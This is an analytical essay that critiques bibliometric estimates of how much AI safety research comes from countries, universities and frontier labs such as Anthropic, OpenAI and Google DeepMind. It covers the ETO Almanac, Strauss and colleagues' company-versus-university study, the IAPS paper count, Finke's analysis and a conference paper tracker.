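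Missing affiliations are another cause, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO's) table contains evidence of them. The counts for the ten leading countries add up to 31,796 articles, and this sum may count articles with authors in two countries twice. The other 24,000 or so articles could all come from elsewhere only if about 26 more countries each had as many as Japan, which is tenth with 931. It is much more likely that thousands of articles have no recorded country. ETO keeps such articles in its overall totals but may not count them for any country or organization, which would lower every country's share.

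The problem seems to have grown over time. Among highly cited articles, the American share fell by 14 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 posts, while China's fell by two and Europe's rose by only two. Other countries may have gained some of the remaining 14 points, but probably not all of them. The 2025 post describes the change as a drop of a couple of percentage points relative to Europe, which suggests that ETO had recalculated the older figures.

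OpenAlex's records then became less complete. Jahn found that the share of 2023 articles that listed an institution fell from 95% to 84% when OpenAlex released a new version in November 2025. The loss also affected earlier years and was worst for articles published by Elsevier. ETO takes in new data weekly, so the 2026 edition may well include these less complete records. That edition no longer has Web of Science to fill the gaps, though its other sources could make up for some of the loss.

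Some of the fall in the American share is real, because other countries' output grew faster. China's rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and India's by 1,481%. The ratio of American to Chinese output helps to separate this real decline from the effect of missing records, which should distort the ratio less than the shares. The United States led China by about 2.1 to 1 in 2018–2023, according to the steady-growth calculation, and by 1.7 to 1 in 2019–2024. It therefore lost ground to China, but the drop in its share from 30% to 21% overstates how much. Google's fall to seventh is not evidence that the company cut back on safety research.

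### Chinese universities and companies

The Almanac covers Chinese institutions more fully than conference datasets and lists of safety organizations do, so it is the best of these sources for judging their place in the field. Chinese institutions were much less prominent in safety research than in AI research generally. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* (2024) puts China's share of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022 at 25% and the American share at 18%, and the five largest producers were all Chinese. In safety research from the same years, China's share was 12% and the American share was 40%. Semafor reported that about 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones.

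Chinese institutions have since moved up the safety ranking. In the 2025 post, Tsinghua was fifth and the only organization in the top ten from outside the United States. It is now second, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with many research institutes, is third. The data revision helped them because it seems to have removed a larger share of American articles than of Chinese ones, but the growth in Chinese output is too large for the revision alone to explain. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu also contributed. They are among the ten leading companies, and their combined total of 363 equals Google's.

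Chinese articles average 35.5 citations, compared with 48.1 for American ones, at least partly because more of the Chinese articles are recent. The difference almost disappears when ETO compares articles only with others from the same year. By that measure, 13.5% of Chinese articles and 13.9% of American ones are highly cited. The figure is 25% for Tsinghua and 20% for Carnegie Mellon.

The Almanac probably still undercounts Chinese research. Its classifier needs an English title or abstract, so it leaves out articles published only in Chinese. The corpus also lacks many journals based in China, because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) and other foreign organizations have lost access to databases that once covered those journals. It is unknown how much safety research the missing journals contain, and ETO advises particular caution with its figures for Chinese organizations.

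## Five AI companies compared with six universities

The Almanac gives no figures for Anthropic or OpenAI, and it combines research on language models with research on every other kind of AI. Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and added the two labs' own websites to their data. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington), using papers from January 2020 to March 2025.

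The working paper appeared in April 2025, and *IEEE Access* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026. Strauss and colleagues report the same totals in the journal version but call the research "risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability". The new name fits better because many of the papers they counted would not meet a narrow definition of safety.

### Selecting and labeling the papers

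Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers with an author at one of the eleven institutions and a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model" in the title or abstract. They removed editorials, retractions and duplicate titles. They then added papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly from a dataset by Delaney and colleagues. They counted everything on those two sites as generative AI research except product promotions, posts that repeated a paper, and system cards (reports companies publish about new models). Citation counts came from Google Scholar. The full set has 9,439 papers.

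To find safety papers, the study first selected those that used at least one of 23 terms. Some terms, such as "oversight" and "value alignment", are fairly specific to safety, but "control", "evaluation", "testing" and "risk" are not, and about half of the papers passed. A language model then screened the titles and abstracts of these papers and rejected most of them. A language model also sorted the remaining 1,178 papers, 12% of the full set, into eight categories.

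| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks and audits of what models can do, their risks and their flaws |
| Alignment | Making systems act as people intend, including making them useful; also deception and reward hacking |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their outputs |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, misuse, theft of models, and leaks of private data |
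| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of groups, and ethical decision-making |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from AI agents, alone or in groups |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and company disclosure |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products in use, such as addiction, persuasion and flattery |

The first two categories are very broad. A benchmark of programming skill could count as testing, and a method for getting a chatbot to follow instructions could count as alignment. Both kinds of work improve a product even if nobody is worried about safety. The companies do best in these two categories, so a narrower definition might reduce their lead.

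The labels are hard to check. The Emerging Technology Observatory published error rates for its classifier, but Strauss and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They also name three different models for the work: o3-mini in the main text, o4-mini for the safety check in the appendix, and GPT-4o-mini under a chart. The keyword filter may also have let in some irrelevant papers. "Transformer" can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment, and universities with engineering departments publish research on both. The later safety check should have removed the irrelevant papers from the safety set, but they would remain in the totals for generative AI.

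### Safety papers by universities and companies

Universities wrote most of the safety papers under both counting methods. The last column below is calculated from Strauss and colleagues' totals.

| | Six universities | Five companies | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, unadjusted | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
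| Citations to all generative AI papers, fractional | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

Fractional counting raises the companies' share of safety papers from about 33% to 37%. The companies kept 67% of their unadjusted total, compared with 55% for the universities, so company staff made up a larger part of the author lists on the papers they worked on. Posts on a lab's own website probably contribute to the difference, since many have no outside authors.

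The unadjusted figures may also count some papers more than once. The two groups' totals, 795 and 383, add up to 1,178. If each paper appeared only once, either no paper had authors from both groups or someone assigned each joint paper to one group. The first is unlikely, since Strauss and colleagues mention some co-authorship between the groups, though surprisingly little. More probably, the dataset has a separate record for each combination of paper and institution, as a passage in the appendix suggests. A paper by Stanford and Berkeley would then count twice for the universities, and there would be fewer than 1,178 distinct safety papers. Fractional counting avoids this problem, so 438 and 255 are the better figures.

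The totals for generative AI also differ between two tables labeled "All Generative AI". One gives 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers, and the other gives 3,140 and 1,272. The differences, 438 and 255, are exactly the numbers of safety papers, so the smaller totals must exclude safety papers.

This affects how much of each side's research is about safety. Strauss and colleagues put it at 12% for the universities and 16% for the companies. The larger totals produce these figures:

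438 ÷ 3,578 = 12.2%

255 ÷ 1,527 = 16.7%

The second percentage should round to 17%. The smaller totals would give 13.9% and 20.0%, but these are ratios of safety papers to other papers, not shares of all papers. Either way, the companies devoted somewhat more of their published generative AI research to safety than the universities did.

### Six universities are not all of academia

The 37% is the companies' share of safety papers from these eleven institutions, not industry's share of all safety research. The five companies include the best-known American frontier labs, but the six universities are a small part of academia. All six are American, so the comparison omits Tsinghua, which ranks second in the Almanac. The six universities average 73 safety papers each by fractional counting. If six more universities that had published as much were included, the companies' share would fall to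 23%. Adding Amazon, Nvidia or the Chinese companies would raise it.

The rule for authors with several affiliations also makes the eleven institutions look larger than they are. An Oxford researcher with a second post at Google DeepMind or Stanford would count entirely for the second institution. It is unclear whether the companies or the universities gain more from this. Strauss and colleagues don't explain how they assigned authors with posts at two of the eleven, such as a Berkeley professor who works part-time at Google DeepMind.

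### The citation lead

The companies' generative AI papers average 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities'. Each institution's citations are fractional too, so if half of a paper's authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI receives half of the paper's citations.

| Institution | Citations | Generative AI papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 69,453 | 969 | 72 |
| Stanford University | 19,701 | 828 | 24 |
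| OpenAI | 17,709 | 64 | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 17,030 | 878 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 13,010 | 433 | 30 |
| Meta | 12,584 | 64 | 196 |
| MIT | 12,276 | 607 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 11,973 | 369 | 32 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 9,705 | 421 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 8,127 | 62 | 131 |
| New York University | 7,136 | 411 | 17 |

Google DeepMind has more citations than the top four universities combined, and 58% of the companies' total. The other four companies together have about 50,000 citations, fewer than the six universities' 79,000. The Google DeepMind entry covers all of Google, which is much larger than the lab alone. Even without Google, the companies lead in citations per paper. The other four average about 90, and Microsoft, the lowest, is slightly ahead of the university with the highest average.

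Anthropic has the most citations for safety papers, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each has far more than any of the universities. For generative AI as a whole, however, Anthropic has the fewest citations of the five companies and fewer than every university except New York University, so safety research must account for a large part of its citations. Google DeepMind is the only company with more safety papers than every university.

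Most of the companies' lead in safety citations comes from alignment and from testing and evaluation, while universities lead in ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues' charts can't support their claim that only academic researchers now study ethics and bias, because the charts leave out any category in which an institution has fewer than 10 papers or 150 citations. Anthropic and OpenAI each have just over 60 papers across all subjects, so either could have published several on bias that don't appear in the charts. Google DeepMind's work on privacy and security is more prominent in the chart of papers than in the chart of citations.

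### The most cited 1%

A few famous papers can raise an average, so Strauss and colleagues also estimated how likely a paper from each group was to be among the most cited 1%. They used logistic regression, a method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to other variables:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β₀ + β(category) + γ(group) + δ(category, group)

- P is the probability that a paper is in the top 1%.
- β₀ is the baseline, for one category and one group.
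- β(category) adjusts for the paper's safety category, or for its not being a safety paper.
- γ(group) adjusts for whether the paper comes from a company or a university.
- δ(category, group) lets the difference between companies and universities vary by category.

They report that coming from a company raises a paper's probability of being in the top 1% from below 1–2% to as much as 9%, and multiplies the odds by 4.5. The 9% can't apply to company papers in general, because the top 1% of 9,439 papers is only about 94, whereas 9% of the dataset's 2,540 unadjusted company papers would be 229. It must describe only the categories in which companies do best. If the odds were 4.5 times higher in every category, about 2.3% of company papers and 0.5% of university papers would be in the top 1%.

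That is still a large difference, which suggests that the companies' choice of subjects doesn't fully explain their lead. But the regression does not adjust for a paper's age, team size or computing power, and large labs may well have bigger teams and more computing power. Strauss and colleagues also give no margin of error, which matters because only about 94 papers had this outcome.

### Missing papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

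The largest known omission is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. It had about 13,000 citations, and Strauss and colleagues describe it as written entirely at OpenAI. Their data contain only an earlier version, a blog post with no citation count. Including the paper would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 citations to about 30,700, putting it ahead of every university instead of behind Stanford. The companies' average would rise from 78 citations per paper to about 87.

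The effect on safety research would be even greater. The figures on the chart of safety citations add up to about 29,500 for all eleven institutions, so adding one alignment paper with 13,000 citations would increase the total by more than 40%. Its omission makes the companies' lead look smaller than it was and shows how much a ranking by citations can depend on a single paper.

Because OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, Anthropic may have received no credit when one of its researchers helped with a university's paper, unless the company also posted the paper on its website. This may partly explain why the companies and universities seem to write so few papers together. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals would be too high if Strauss and colleagues gave each company full credit for papers they found only on its research page. Fractional counting requires every author's employer, which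 a research page may not list, and they don't explain how they divided credit for these papers.

Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they warn that this probably understates the companies' impact. Meta's total of 64 papers on generative AI in five years seems implausibly low. The Almanac counts 124 Meta articles on safety alone between 2019 and 2024, although it includes any article with at least one Meta-affiliated author and uses a broader definition. Meta's average of 196 citations per paper is equally doubtful, because the missing papers may be cited less than those in OpenAlex.

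### Commercial incentives as an explanation

Strauss and colleagues conclude that commercial incentives increasingly shape what companies study. They argue that alignment and testing help a company release a product people want to use, whereas research on harm from products already on sale could scare off customers or help someone sue. Their project at the Social Science Research Council promotes disclosure by AI companies, and in the paper they recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI systems.

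Strauss and colleagues' main evidence is a separate keyword search for eight neglected subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These appear in 4% of company papers on generative AI and 6% of university papers. The gap is widest for medicine and misinformation, each of which appears in about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5–0.6% of company papers. Behavioral risks such as persuasion and flattery, however, appear in about 0.4% of each group's papers (16 from universities and 6 from companies). Accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, is covered in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues also asked two language models to sort the papers on testing. Only 15–35% of these dealt substantially with systems already in use, and the proportion was similar for companies and universities.

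*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the findings, overstates the contrast between companies and universities. It reports that 96% of the companies' safety research deals only with problems that arise before a product's release. But the remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. The working paper also gives the percentage of papers on each of the eight neglected subjects that are about safety. If those percentages are the same for companies and universities, the eight subjects account for roughly 12% of the companies' safety papers and 19% of the universities'. Universities still give these subjects more attention, but the companies' share is about three times the 4% in the summary.

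Commercial incentives may well explain some of this, but Strauss and colleagues also name concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. That concern would also lead researchers to concentrate on a model's behavior before its release, so the research topics alone can't show which motive was stronger.

### Access and fame as an explanation

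Commercial incentives could explain which subjects companies choose, but not why other researchers cite their papers so much more often. Access to large models is a more likely cause of the citation gap. Few universities can train models as large as a frontier lab's, and thousands of people who build on a widely used model or training method may cite the paper that introduced it.

The advantage extends to other areas of AI research and to other companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, found that industry-funded papers had greater citation impact than other papers. It also found that industry-funded research was more insular, which would add to the companies' citations if their researchers mostly cite each other. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies in which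 papers by companies, alone or with universities, topped citation rankings, and lists computing power and private data among the companies' advantages. The literature table in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) includes a study of AI conference papers that found company teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and proposed more of the best-performing models.

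The evidence on whether computing power makes research more influential is mixed. Hao and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers with more graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, published more successfully and received more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which examined papers from leading language-processing conferences, concludes that extra computing power does not guarantee influence. Both findings could be true, since having enough chips to train a new model may matter much more than having a few extra for an ordinary experiment.

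Fame probably adds to the companies' lead, as *KnowMe Paper Radar* suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have products, press coverage and large audiences, so a paper on one of their websites may reach many more readers than an equally good one from a university.

Citations are therefore a poor guide to how much safety research each side produced. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that citation totals don't account for originality, and that universities often establish fundamental ideas that companies then apply and refine. They did not separate fundamental from applied research, so their data can't show how often this happened.

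### Changes over time

The number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues point to the lab's growing work on products and mention a *Financial Times* report that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. Either could have reduced its output. The number also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and universities don't have the same reasons for secrecy. Those universities are unlikely to have written fewer papers about language models in 2024, when interest in the subject was growing quickly. Incomplete affiliation records for recent papers, like those Jahn later found in OpenAlex, are a more likely cause of at least part of the fall.

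Strauss and colleagues compare safety research from 2020–2022 with safety research from 2023 to March 2025. Work on alignment and on testing and evaluation increased sharply, although the second period was nine months shorter. Policy and post-deployment risks remained low priorities for the companies, and there was little work on the safety of AI agents. Strauss and colleagues don't publish yearly safety totals for the companies and the universities, so readers can't tell from their figures whether the companies' 37% share was rising or falling.

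## What the frontier labs publish themselves

The comparison of five companies with six universities took some of its data on Anthropic and OpenAI from an earlier count that defined safety much more narrowly. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for technical work that makes AI systems less likely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year combined. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid funding research the companies would do anyway.

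Starting from the companies picks up papers on their own websites that databases miss. But it doesn't count everyone else's papers, so the 80 papers alone can't show what share of safety research the labs produce.

### The 80 papers

Delaney and colleagues included a paper if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author listed one of them as an affiliation. They searched the websites by hand. To find papers missing from the websites, they used a program to search a large preprint server for papers that had both a first author at one of the companies and a safety-related term in the title. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further when they were unsure.

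The definition leaves out work on the risks of systems already in use, on technical tools for AI governance, and on helping society withstand misuse. It also covers only some work on unlearning (making a model forget things). Delaney and colleagues counted papers that aimed to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons, but not those that aimed to remove facts about private individuals. They also left out Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, whereas the previous section's figures for Google DeepMind cover all of Google.

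Four subjects account for 69 of the 80 papers. Thirty-one are on improving the human feedback that companies use to train models, 19 on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its behavior), 10 on robustness, and 9 on safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or tendencies. The other 11 papers cover five subjects. None of the 80 papers is on multi-agent safety (the risks when AI systems interact) or controlling untrusted models.

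The labs' share of safety research therefore probably varies widely by subject. Human feedback, their largest subject, is also among the most useful for building products. Delaney and colleagues named three subjects that companies had little reason to take up: multi-agent safety, new kinds of AI that would be safe by design (2 papers), and deliberately building models with dangerous traits to study them (1 paper). They thought these might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

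A lab with a count of zero may still have done relevant work. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and has published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their rules missed this and related work, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere, and in others because DeepMind's website didn't link to the paper or the title lacked the required words.

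Their first version missed further papers because the code that searched the preprint server had errors, and they finalized a corrected version on 25 September 2024. One sentence in the corrected version still gives Anthropic's count as 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the corrected total is 19. If Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19, its share is 63%, and the other two labs wrote the remaining seven.

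Even the corrected figures are doubtful for Google DeepMind. Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability there, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post sharing the report on the discussion site LessWrong. He said the data missed about half of the lab's interpretability output from the period, and listed five papers and two blog posts. Two of the papers counted as interpretability only under a loose definition. Delaney replied that neither search would have found most of the items, and declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently. Adding all seven would double the combined total for Google DeepMind and OpenAI and reduce Anthropic's share from 63% to 46%.

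Conmy also thought the human feedback category was too broad, since it seemed to include almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned alignment. This would make the labs' total too high. If ten of the 31 papers were product research, for example, the total would fall by an eighth.

Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, saw the small number of papers as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading labs. Cirstea would not have been surprised if outsiders had written more papers on unlearning alone. Cirstea may be right, but the comparison is fair only if the outside papers meet the same definition, and few of the articles in the *Research Almanac* would.

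Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Cirstea that counting papers was a poor method. Greenblatt thought that about as much research was done outside the labs as inside them, and that the outside research had probably done more for safety in total. Greenblatt worked outside the labs and gave no figures to support this opinion.

Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* collects company research that bears on existential risk. Stein-Perlman planned to measure quality more systematically by having safety researchers score each paper. The scores would have provided, at least for the labs, the kind of value weights Leech asked about in 2020. Stein-Perlman gave up on the scoring, mainly because scorers seemed too hard to find.

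### Safety as a share of each lab's output

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, studied the same three companies but asked how much of what each one publishes is about safety. This is a different fraction from the labs' share of the field:

safety's share of a lab's output = the lab's safety publications ÷ all the lab's publications

a lab's share of safety research = the lab's safety publications ÷ everyone's safety publications

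Safety's share of a lab's output can fall while the lab's share of the safety field rises. If a lab publishes 10 safety papers out of 20 in one year and 15 out of 40 in the next, safety's share of its output falls from 50% to 37.5%. But the lab has published 50% more safety papers, so its share of the field could well have risen.

Finke, a statistics student at ETH Zurich, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. Finke used Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the probability for safety to zero or one, then fitted a line made of straight segments to each company's results to estimate how the share of safety publications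 changed over time.

Safety's share of published research clearly fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, where much of the research was on applications and experimental capabilities. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data can't support a firm ranking.

The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year. If three of six posts in a year were about safety, the 90% margin of error for that year alone would be about 34 percentage points either way. Fitting a line through neighboring years narrows the margin, provided the true share changed gradually.

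Titles are also weak evidence of a publication's topic. A model given only the title might easily misclassify Anthropic's safety post "Subliminal Learning". Delaney and colleagues avoided this problem by reading abstracts.

Finke thought the measurement was accurate but doubted how much it reveals about a company's commitment to safety. Finke's main criticism was that the analysis counts every publication equally. An entry in Google DeepMind's index is usually an ordinary paper, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to display on their blogs, and OpenAI seems to be more selective. Finke thought Google DeepMind's share was probably the best guide to how a lab's researchers spend their time. Finke suggested that a better study would use preprints and perhaps weight them by the number of authors.

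Despite these doubts, Finke concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023. The evidence for this is weak. Finke acknowledged that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its capabilities and product staff publish more. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched.

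The commenter used Claude to list 15 examples, a few of which are announcements or guides. One describes a deliberately misaligned model. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies in general to avoid this type of research, though they thought Anthropic might continue it. If half of the 86 posts in the sample were about safety, adding these 15 would raise the share to 57%. Most of the 15 date from 2025, so leaving them out would make the recent decline look steeper than it was. Finke agreed that a second version should include the alignment blog.

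Another commenter noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini language models, which lowers safety's share of its output. A lab that worked only on language models could do the same amount of safety research and have a much higher share.

### Research the labs keep internal

The same commenter argued that public data can't answer Finke's question, because the labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke had assumed that the labs would publish successful results after about six months.

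Reports from 2025 suggest that publishing became harder at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former scientists there, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports that researchers needed several approvals and that certain papers had to wait six months. The delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to the *Financial Times* text quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company blocked other papers altogether, including some with sensitive information about Gemini.

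All four articles rely on the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. The rules they describe also seem to target commercially valuable research much more than safety research.

The two kinds overlap, though. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more useful. Delaney and colleagues thought that a company might therefore withhold safety results to keep them from competitors, or not bother to write them up. They expected robustness research to be especially likely to stay internal, since publishing a defense can help people get around it. If they were right, the count of ten robustness papers understates the labs' work more than the count of 19 interpretability papers does.

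Finke wrote in January 2026 that safety researchers he or she knew at Google DeepMind reported difficulty getting permission to publish. Stein-Perlman also thought that labs make their safety researchers publish less than they otherwise would. Neither gave numbers, and the detailed reports are all about Google DeepMind, so they don't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI hold back more or less than it does.

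Secrecy can raise one of Finke's and Delaney's fractions while lowering the other. Suppose that a lab completes 100 projects, 30 of them about safety, and publishes 20 of the safety projects and 20 of the rest. Researchers elsewhere complete 80 safety projects and publish them all. Safety then accounts for 50% of the lab's published projects but only 30% of its completed ones, while the lab accounts for 20% of all published safety projects but about 27% of all completed ones.

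| | Completed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's safety projects | 30 | 20 |
| The lab's other projects | 70 | 20 |
| Safety projects elsewhere | 80 | 80 |
| Safety's share of the lab's output | 30% | 50% |
| The lab's share of safety research | 27% | 20% |

Someone who looked only at publications would overestimate how much the lab cared about safety and underestimate how much it contributed to the field. Real labs' publications are probably misleading in the same ways, since the labs have stronger commercial reasons to hide capabilities research than safety research, but the size of the effect is unknown.

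A six-month publication delay matters less than a ban because the paper eventually appears. The delay would lower the labs' share only in the last months a study covers. A study ending in December 2025, for example, would miss any delayed paper finished since that summer.

### Blog posts and mentored papers

Delaney and colleagues let each company decide what counted as a paper. They included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because its website listed them as papers. They left out Alignment Forum posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that Conmy considered comparable in standard. This favors Anthropic over Google DeepMind. Comparing the 80 papers with a count of only formal university papers would also inflate the labs' share of the field, since academics write informal posts too.

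Leaving out everything informal would undercount the labs' research. Labs sometimes publish finished safety research only as a post, while university researchers usually need a paper for their careers. Stein-Perlman included other formats in the list for this reason, but warned that some items are much more valuable than others and called the spreadsheet unreliable. Finke's method gives a short company blog post the same weight as a long technical report.

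The first-author rule mostly lowers the labs' total, because lab researchers often co-author work that people elsewhere lead. In the hypothetical four-author paper from the first section, the first author was a university student and a lab employee was the mentor. Delaney and colleagues would have left that paper out unless the lab had put it on its website. Stein-Perlman's list also mostly omits collaborations with outside researchers, including those through MATS, which Stein-Perlman admitted was a serious weakness.

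The rule can also give a lab too much credit. If a lab employee is the first author of a paper with five academic coauthors, Delaney and colleagues would count the whole paper as the lab's, while fractional counting would give the lab only a sixth. The same happens when a lab's website features a paper that a university team led. The errors would cancel out only if these cases were about as common as mentored papers, which is unlikely because Delaney and colleagues searched for a lab's name only beside the first author.

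## Safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences

A conference's list of accepted papers includes everyone's work, so unlike a lab's website, it can be used to calculate each lab's share of the total. A tracker released in 2026 covers the three largest machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It includes 55,794 papers from 2019 onward, but none from NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to be included. Its developers classify 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses, gave them a grant.

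### Labeling the papers

The developers gave each title and abstract to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, which put the paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The safety class is narrowly defined as work on frontier systems and misalignment, so many papers that the Emerging Technology Observatory would count as safety belong to another class here. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper.

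| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers increased 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the number of accepted papers increased 4.4-fold. The share of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS 2026 should raise the last row's counts much more than its percentage.

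The totals seem reliable. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives the same number of accepted papers as the tracker for 2020, 2022 and 2023. The largest difference is in 2021, when the tracker has 298 more, but using the lower total would still give a share of 0.7%. ICLR (2026) reports accepting 5,355 papers in 2026, which leaves 6,624 of the tracker's papers for that year to ICML.

The safety labels are less certain. The tracker's developers mention only adjusting their instructions to the model until the classifications seemed fair, whereas Silva, who used a similar classifier, checked its labels against a second model and human judgment. The tracker's developers do publish the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can look for mistakes.

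Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four subjects make up 73% of the safety papers. Only nine papers are on controlling untrusted models, and five are on models that researchers deliberately made misaligned to study them. Organizations that specialize in those two subjects will barely appear in a conference count, even if they write many papers.

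The definition may also be broader than it sounds, because papers on alignment training can be product research, as can the papers on human feedback in the count by Delaney and colleagues. The developers acknowledge that their set can include narrow topics only vaguely connected to realistic risks. They considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that even people's judgments could conflict.

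### Searching the full texts

To find out who produced or supported the safety papers, the developers listed safety organizations, programs and funders, then searched for their names on each paper's first page and at the start of its acknowledgments. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention, and chose the paper's primary organization.

The developers retrieved the full text of all but 45 safety papers. The missing papers are from ICML 2026, and their titles changed between submission and publication. Of the other 2,283, about 600 (26%) had a link to something on the list.

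A company counts as a paper's primary organization only if its authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind author among several academics isn't enough. The developers deliberately set a looser standard for other organizations, and fellowship programs can qualify even if the paper names them only in the acknowledgments.

The developers can credit only organizations on their list, whether they count by primary organization or by any affiliation. The list must leave out most universities, because otherwise far more than 26% of the papers would have a link to a listed organization.

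### Papers by organization

MATS is the primary organization on 48 papers, the most of any organization. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal with close ties to universities, is second with 46, and Google DeepMind is third with 42. Google DeepMind is affiliated with 107 papers in total, OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Google DeepMind therefore led 39% of the papers it took part in. The developers attribute the gap between the two counts to lab researchers who co-author or mentor work led elsewhere.

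The order of the top three by primary organization means little because the differences are small and the developers did not credit papers consistently. They admit that they credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Reassigning five of Mila's papers to other organizations would put it behind Google DeepMind.

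Mila's size also raises its total. Mila (2026) lists 70 main-conference papers at ICLR 2026 with at least one Mila researcher among the authors, and its list for ICML 2026 has 82. Those 152 papers are 1.3% of the papers the two conferences accepted. If Mila had written the same share of safety papers over the whole period, it would have about 29. It has 46, which suggests that it works on safety more than most institutes do, but a large university with no particular interest in safety could also reach a respectable total. The tracker doesn't count most universities, so it can't show this.

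The rule about acknowledgments raises MATS's count, since counting only affiliations would miss papers whose fellows listed only a university. But the search doesn't reach acknowledgments deep in an appendix, so it probably still misses some of MATS's papers.

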